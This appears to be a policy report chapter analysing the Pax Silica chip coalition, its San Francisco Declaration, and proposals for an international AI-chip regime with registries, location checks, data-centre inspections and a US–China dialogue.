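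Before India joined Pax Silica, the AI Diffusion Rule had put it in the middle group of countries, with a national cap on chips. The coalition's founding declaration says members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, but this does not entitle India to any chips. The Carnegie Endowment called India's change of status a reversal and noted in March 2026 that Washington had not yet attached any licensing requirements to it.

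The EU joined Pax Silica after the European Commission consulted the US State Department and confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding. France and several other members had asked whether the initiative would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and investment screening, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported it, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Paulic, in *EU member states set to authorise Commission*, quotes a further assurance that cooperation would be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy of the European Union". A senior Commission official signed the declaration in Washington on 23 June under a mandate from the member states, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026).

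The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the same week. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) presents membership as a way to keep the country's leading role in the chip industry. Joining did not settle the Dutch dispute with Washington over ASML, and in November the Dutch government was still trying to stop the MATCH Act.

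Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica but has not signed its declaration, probably because nearly all the members recognise Beijing instead of Taipei. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* calls Taiwan a "non-signatory participant", while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts it as part of the group.

### What members receive

Officials from at least two dozen countries came to the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026 looking for partners and investors, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Gulf members hope their cheap energy will attract AI companies, though they still need American approval for large chip purchases.

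The public money on offer is small. In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The full $250 million would equal less than 3% of ASML's 2025 sales to China, too little to compensate a producing state for giving up a market of that size.

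The best-known project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City in the Philippines, mainly for advanced manufacturing. In May, the head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups oppose the zone because they expect to lose land.

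Another project, the Silicon Highway, could help detect diversion. It would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to flag suspicious shipments, starting in Panama, and would speed up customs for trusted shippers. The State Department offered up to $50 million and closed applications in August, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received an award by mid-November. For chip controls, the system would be more useful in Singapore or Malaysia than in Panama, since most reported smuggling cases have passed through Southeast Asia. It would also not detect remote access to chips, because the chips do not move.

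Members may gain most from new suppliers and customers. China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Australia, Chile and Kazakhstan have minerals to sell, and Japan and South Korea want to buy them from somewhere other than China. This kind of cooperation is much easier than a joint embargo because both sides gain from the trade and neither has to turn away a customer.

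### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments, the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a "Founders Retreat" on 15 November 2026. The declaration, which Tulsa Today reprints in full, sets out the signatories' "common understanding" of two things they want to protect.

1. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge and components essential to AI supply chains, and the means of producing them. They qualify if their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage". They also qualify if unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the signatories' security.
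2. Critical infrastructure is the physical and digital systems behind those supply chains. The examples include ports, transport and communications networks, the energy and computer systems they depend on, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Harm can come from disruption, from hostile control or from exposure of the data that passes through.

The signatories then affirm that safeguarding both "is a shared endeavor" and that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". They also resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, joint work on supply chains, secure hubs and "safe harbors" for those chains, and the security of AI itself. None has export controls in its title, though the group on AI security could take them up.

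The words "economic leverage" broaden the usual case for export controls. Western governments have traditionally justified these controls on the basis of military risk, and have found it harder to justify restricting ordinary commercial goods. A country that has signed this definition has accepted in principle that a technology may deserve protection because a rival could use it to put economic pressure on others. That could help a future negotiator, but it doesn't affect any shipment now.

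### What the signatories did not promise

The San Francisco Declaration has no common control list. It sets a general test for what is sensitive but lists no models, thresholds or performance figures, and it does not name the hostile actors. Officials in Tokyo and Washington could apply the test to the same etching machine and reach different answers without breaching the declaration.

Pax Silica does not commit any member to refuse an export licence. Even if all ten governments agreed that a Tokyo Electron machine was sensitive, Japan could still approve its sale to a Chinese memory maker. A sale with a Japanese licence is not an illicit or unauthorised transfer, and Japan need not regard the buyer as hostile. The United States could defend its licences for Nvidia's H200 on the same grounds.

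The text also doesn't provide for inspections, mandatory sales reports or penalties. Even Wassenaar is stricter, since its members share a control list and report certain sales to one another.

Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* quotes Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, as saying the signatories are translating a shared vision into "practical steps". The working groups could produce such steps, but so far they have only been proposed.

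Britain is the only European signatory. Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on 3 December, and no other European government appears to have signed since the retreat. This is weak evidence of European reluctance, because the ten signatories are the first ten countries to join Pax Silica, and the State Department may have invited only the early members. Still, the agreement excludes the Netherlands, which supplies EUV machines, Germany, which supplies the optics inside them, and Taiwan, which supplies most of the world's advanced chips.

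### Can loose commitments lead to binding ones?

Supporters can argue that a group with few obligations brings in states that would never join an embargo, and that regular meetings will make it easier for officials to agree on rules later. IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* quotes Helberg calling the founding text "an operational document for a new economic security consensus". The Lowy Institute sees the vagueness as an opportunity for Australia, which can still influence what the group becomes. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* describes a similar hope in Europe of shaping the rules from inside, but also a fear that Europe is accepting an export-control regime designed in Washington.

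History partly supports this argument. CoCom lasted decades without a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group needed about two years from its first meetings to agree on guidelines, so Pax Silica's lack of a list after one year is not decisive. But the governments in both older groups met to restrict exports. Pax Silica's members came mainly for investment and secure supplies, and some may leave or stop attending if discussions turn to lost sales.

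Sceptics hold that states have signed because they give up nothing by signing. The EU's demand for assurances supports this view, as does the ease with which members maintain ties with China. The Standard reports that within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and Singapore's prime minister promoted cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" on 16 November but announced no countermeasures, according to Tseng (2026) in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*.

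Members never promised to avoid China, so none of this is disloyal. But it does mean that a government's signature is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to turn down a valuable order.

The two-supplier example shows why the terms of the benefits matter. Suppose A resumes selling whenever B sells and offers B projects worth 3 a year.

| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| No projects | 4 | 6 |
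| Projects for every member | 7 | 9 |
| Projects only if B withholds | 7 | 6 |

B accepts the projects and keeps selling if every member gets them, but withholds if selling would mean losing them. Pax Silica's members currently get its benefits whatever their export policy, so the benefits give them no reason to tighten controls. Making the benefits conditional would give the group more influence over exports, but governments that joined on the understanding that nothing was binding would probably object.

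On chip controls, the sceptics have the better case so far. Pax Silica is more likely to succeed with minerals, ports and factories, where its members want much the same thing. Success there could also help chip controls indirectly, since a country with another source of magnets has less to fear from Chinese retaliation.

### Evidence that would settle the question

More members, summits and declarations would fit either view. A better test is whether governments adopt measures that their own companies would rather avoid.

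National control lists are public, so outsiders can check whether members add the same items at the same thresholds, as several countries did with quantum computers in 2024. New controls in India or the Gulf states would be especially informative because those countries took no part in the 2023 agreement on chipmaking machines. Dutch or Japanese alignment in 2027 would be harder to interpret if the MATCH Act had passed, since the two governments might be responding to its deadline.

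Shared enforcement data would be another good sign. Singapore says it got little from Washington in the Megaspeed case. If members exchanged customs records, licence refusals and warnings about suspicious buyers, they should be able to trace a similar company much faster. They might keep the exchange secret, but joint investigations and seizures would eventually become public.

American licensing decisions will also show whether membership is becoming tied to conduct. BIS already considers how well a country cooperates when it reviews license applications for Singapore. If BIS published the steps that would earn Singapore an exemption and offered other members the same terms, it would create that tie for the first time. A private arrangement for Singapore alone would be another individual deal.

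The working groups may provide the earliest evidence. Officials in San Francisco discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM. That period ends in mid-May 2027. A shared list of sensitive items by then, even a voluntary one, would be a real advance on the San Francisco text.

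## Proposals for a permanent international regime on AI chips

Several researchers have proposed a permanent regime for AI chips, with written rules, inspectors and consequences for states that refuse to take part. No government has adopted any of these proposals. The proposals differ most in how they treat China. One would start with the countries that make chips, which would sell to any state that accepts common safety rules. Others would put the same limits on every country, including the United States and China.

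### Chips in return for safety rules

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that regulate their biggest training runs to a common standard. A new International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set the standard and check that states meet it. Governments would make developers announce these runs in advance, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and let outside experts test new models.

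The agreement needs only five founders: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Any other state could join by adopting the rules, and its companies could then keep buying the best chips. The agency would also promote research and help members share the benefits of AI. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which buyers accept inspection in return for access.

A state that refused could still buy ordinary chips, but not enough advanced ones to train a leading model. It could regain access by complying later. Belfield thinks stockpiling would not help such a state much, because the chips would be out of date within a few years.

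Belfield expects China to stay outside the agreement, at least initially. China and the United States distrust each other, China objects to the existing export controls, and American allies would worry about espionage by inspectors. He argues that the agreement would still offer China a way to earn access to chips.

### A worldwide limit on training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to stop the largest training runs everywhere. It would forbid training above a set number of operations, with 10²⁵ as a possible starting point. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at twice that number.

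One proposal compares its system to income tax. The law defines taxable income, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Similarly, governments would limit how many chips factories may produce and how much computing one training run may use. Licences and limits built into the hardware would block most violations in advance. Auditors would then check shipments and computer logs, and authorities could seize illegal chips or fine data centres.

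Every country would ideally join the Pause Button proposal. Members would give up the largest training runs and gain some assurance that nobody else was carrying them out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, lists export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment among the Pause Button's measures. (Raymond Koopmanschap also co-wrote the Pause Button paper.) A state that refused to join and had no chip factories would therefore run short of new chips. China could hold out much longer because it has its own factories.

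### Equal limits for the United States and China

The most detailed reciprocal proposal is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members all accepted the same limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Members would move their AI chips into monitored facilities and switch off any chips if inspectors could not verify how they were being used.

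These limits are very strict. The November 2026 rule on remote access allows about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take less than six weeks to reach the amount of computation the treaty would ban. The treaty would also monitor groups as small as 16 H100s.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Compute Pause Button | US–China treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Producing states, then importers that regulate AI | Ideally every state | A coalition led by the US and China |
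| What members accept | Common safety rules and inspection | No training above about 10²⁵ operations | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and chips in monitored sites |
| What members receive | Advanced chips and shared benefits | Assurance that others obey the limit | Assurance that the rival obeys the limit |
| What refusers face | No large purchases of advanced chips | Export controls on chips and equipment | The same export controls, and no cloud access |

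The Secure Chips Agreement should find it easier to recruit members because importing states get something they can use immediately. Under a limit on training, members get only other states' restraint, which is of little use unless they can verify it.

### Counting chips and recording their owners

Inspectors would begin at the factories. Because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI processors, a small team could count finished chips there. In Koopmanschap and Barten's account, inspectors would follow each new chip through testing and packaging until it was installed in an approved data centre.

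Each chip would then need an identity and a registered owner. Belfield thinks a basic registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Every seller would record the next owner. If a chip went missing, its last registered owner would be responsible, which would give companies a reason to check their customers. Auditors could visit a random sample of owners, since anyone who wanted to train a leading model would have to divert many thousands of chips.

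Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remainder but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

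### Confirming where a chip is

A registry shows where a chip should be. To check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. The server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

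For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres.

A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore proves that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, but it cannot show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance that each server's reply time allows.

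A slow reply proves much less. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom take a straight route, so a chip that really is 1,000 kilometres away may take longer than 10 milliseconds to reply. Congestion can also delay a reply. But a distant chip can seem closer only if someone has copied its secret key to a device near the server, so the method depends on protecting that key.

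Belfield underestimates how easy it is to detect that a chip has moved a long way. He writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would take a few microseconds longer to respond, but each microsecond of round-trip delay corresponds to only 150 metres. A signal takes at least 52 milliseconds to travel from Frankfurt to Beijing and back.

Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and considers the software version achievable in the near term. The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. These measures would not reveal who is using a chip remotely.

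### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could visit a registered data centre, compare serial numbers with the registry and look for signs of tampering. They could also install cameras and measure electricity use and network traffic. Programs that analyse such measurements have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but in data centres whose operators were not trying to hide it. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against deliberate disguise.

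Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would pick two copies and rerun the steps between them. If the result did not match the later copy, the declaration would probably be false. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and secure against a determined cheat.

Companies will worry that inspections could expose their trade secrets. American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons for this reason in the 1990s. Belfield suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

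Finding undeclared data centres is a separate problem. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need to reach different limits, again at 40% of top speed.

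| H100s at the site | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | Usually |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | Unreliably |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | No |

A site too small for satellites to find reliably could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in a month, so a limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a data centre with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better with informants and intercepted messages.

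If inspectors tracked every new chip, hidden sites would contain only chips made before the agreement. Those chips would wear out or become outdated within a few years, so hidden sites would matter less over time and the early years would be the most dangerous.

### Hardware that limits or reports use

Some designers want to build part of the inspection into the chip itself. A built-in meter could count operations and report the total, or stop the chip when the count reached a limit. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip would periodically need a new digital licence and would drop to 1% of its normal performance without one, so a smuggled chip would soon become almost useless.

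The H100 already has counters for operations and network traffic to help engineers find faults, but Ansari judges them poorly protected against deliberate falsification. Leading chip firms might need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure versions, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, an agreement could not rely on built-in counters until the early 2030s.

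China would also have to trust a device that might contain an American back door. Its suspicion would be reasonable, since many experts believe the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard. In *Part III* of a study of hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest putting two security processors on each chip, one from each rival bloc. If their outputs did not match, the chip would lock. Alternatively, each bloc could build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, which would give the builder a reason to make it as strong as possible.

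Both sides would also watch the factories and test random samples. Suppose inspectors take apart one chip in 1,000, and a cheat has slipped 1,000 altered chips into production. The chance that at least one of them is in the sample is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance of detection by sampling is 95% with 3,000 altered chips, but below 10% with 100. Sampling would therefore work well against a plan to train a large model on altered chips, but it would do little against the theft of a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device might be enough.

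Ansari's ratings from April 2026 show how far the methods have got.

| Task | Usable now | Needs engineering work | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and registering chips | Analysis of trade data | A registry of individual chips | Identifiers that nobody can copy |
| Confirming location | – | Timing replies with software | Tamper-resistant hardware for timing |
| Inspecting data centres | Site visits, electricity meters, cloud companies' records | Recognising disguised training | Proof of how a developer trained a model |
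| Limiting use | Cloud companies refusing customers | Licences based on existing security features | Secure meters and off-switches |

The methods usable now could support a registry and spot checks. A treaty between rivals would need more of what the table's last column lists, unless both sides were willing to admit inspectors permanently.

### The case for a regime

AI chips are a better target for an agreement than most dual-use goods. Belfield writes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips. The most advanced AI chips also account for fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so a regime could exempt phones, cars and ordinary computers.

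These chips are also hard to replace, and buyers need new generations to stay competitive. The regime could therefore offer members something valuable every year, unlike a treaty whose benefits all come when a state signs.

States also share some of the risks. A criminal group could use a model stolen from one country to attack computer networks in another, and a developer that lost control of a powerful system might harm people in other countries. Critics of a nuclear-style agency reply that governments do not yet agree on how serious these dangers are. Belfield hopes that independent tests of new models will provide evidence of the dangers. That evidence might persuade governments to regulate, though they could still disagree about who should bear the cost.

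### Objections and replies

More efficient algorithms weaken any limit on compute. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. They can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before answering or by training it further, which Ansari says typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could then produce it in ten months instead of eight years.

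Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly lower the limit, based on tests of how much compute a given level of performance requires. But a lower limit covers more companies and smaller sites, which are harder to find. Training methods that link distant computers over the internet make this problem worse. Supporters can fairly answer that larger clusters will still produce the most capable models, so controlling them could give states several years to prepare for cheaper versions. This is a good argument for a temporary regime, but it is weaker for a permanent one.

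Chinese production is a greater problem for Belfield's agreement than for the other designs. In 2024 he thought China was years or decades from making AI chips independently. It still makes far fewer than it needs, but it already makes hundreds of thousands a year. A group of American allies cannot count chips in Chinese factories, and the more chips China makes, the less it would gain from joining to import them. Reciprocal limits would bring those factories under inspection too. Growing Chinese output therefore strengthens the case for including China, and for doing so early, while the United States still has chips to offer in return.

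Importing states fear American control. An off-switch in every chip would let whoever issued the licences shut down another country's hospitals or banks. The IAEA, by comparison, inspects reactors but cannot switch them off. One proposal would require all or most of a group of governments to approve any use of such powers. An independent agency could also decide which importers comply, which Washington now decides alone. Either change would help, but the United States would have to give up power it already has, and it has shown no interest in doing so.

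Poorer states could lose out even if nobody meant to exclude them. They own few advanced chips, so they would have little influence over the rules, and many lack the staff to regulate AI developers. Because Belfield's agreement restricts only large purchases, a university in Kenya could still buy the chips it needed. But a government that wanted to train its own large model would face more obstacles than one that had done so before the rules existed. Belfield admits that critics could call this as unfair as the nuclear treaty's division between states with and without weapons.

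His agency's duty to share benefits is a partial answer. He cites French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a separate scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. A guaranteed share of new chips would be a stronger offer, because suppliers can cut an aid budget more easily than they can break a published quota.

Finally, a state might gain a great deal by cheating. Let *V* be what membership is worth to it and *G* the extra gain from a secret training run. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *d*, and the cheat then loses both, it will obey only when

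*d* > *G* ÷ (*V* + *G*).

If membership is worth 10 to a state and cheating would add 6, the state will comply only if the chance of detection is above 37.5%. If a secret training run could bring a decisive lead worth 30, that threshold rises to 75%. A state with its own chip industry might value membership at only 2, and with the same lead at stake, it would comply only if detection were about 94% likely.

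Supporters reply that inspectors would combine several methods. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. A secret model is also worth less than an open one, because using it widely requires many more chips and gives other people a chance to notice. Still, no set of methods available today comes near 94% for a well-hidden site. Detection also deters nobody unless a penalty follows, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the penalties for others to work out.

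### Would members cut off a "compute haven"?

Belfield argues that members would refuse to sell chips to a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money, because such a state would threaten their security and undercut their companies.

Events since he wrote give this claim limited support. The Southeast Asian data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies let those companies avoid export controls rather than safety rules, but the commercial temptation was the same. The US government tolerated the data centres for eighteen months, then required licences instead of cutting off supply.

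The Gulf agreements also suggest that a rich customer can negotiate. Belfield expected the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent his proposed agreement because they imported many chips and had no effective regulation of advanced AI. Members would probably act against a haven that helped a rival and had little to offer them, but they would be slower to act against an ally or a large investor.

He also assumes that the main supplier has strict rules of its own. In 2024, the United States required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025, and he now opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If the United States became the haven, the other members would have to withhold machines and chips from the country that designs most of the chips and protects several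 members militarily, and nothing in the history of chip controls suggests that they would.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, though not limits on compute. Their negotiators raised AI during trade talks in September 2026, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

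The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up is meant to stop serious incidents from escalating. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when it would open, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. Trump also made clear that he was not offering to slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A treaty with inspectors in American data centres would require that kind of openness.

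On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

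Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the overall relationship.

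The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Counting chips would not help verify such a promise.

Neither government has announced chips as a topic for the dialogue. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in China's account of the meeting, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, although the American rule on remote access took effect that day. Trump did tell Fox News that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He did not ask for Chinese safety rules or inspections in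 return.
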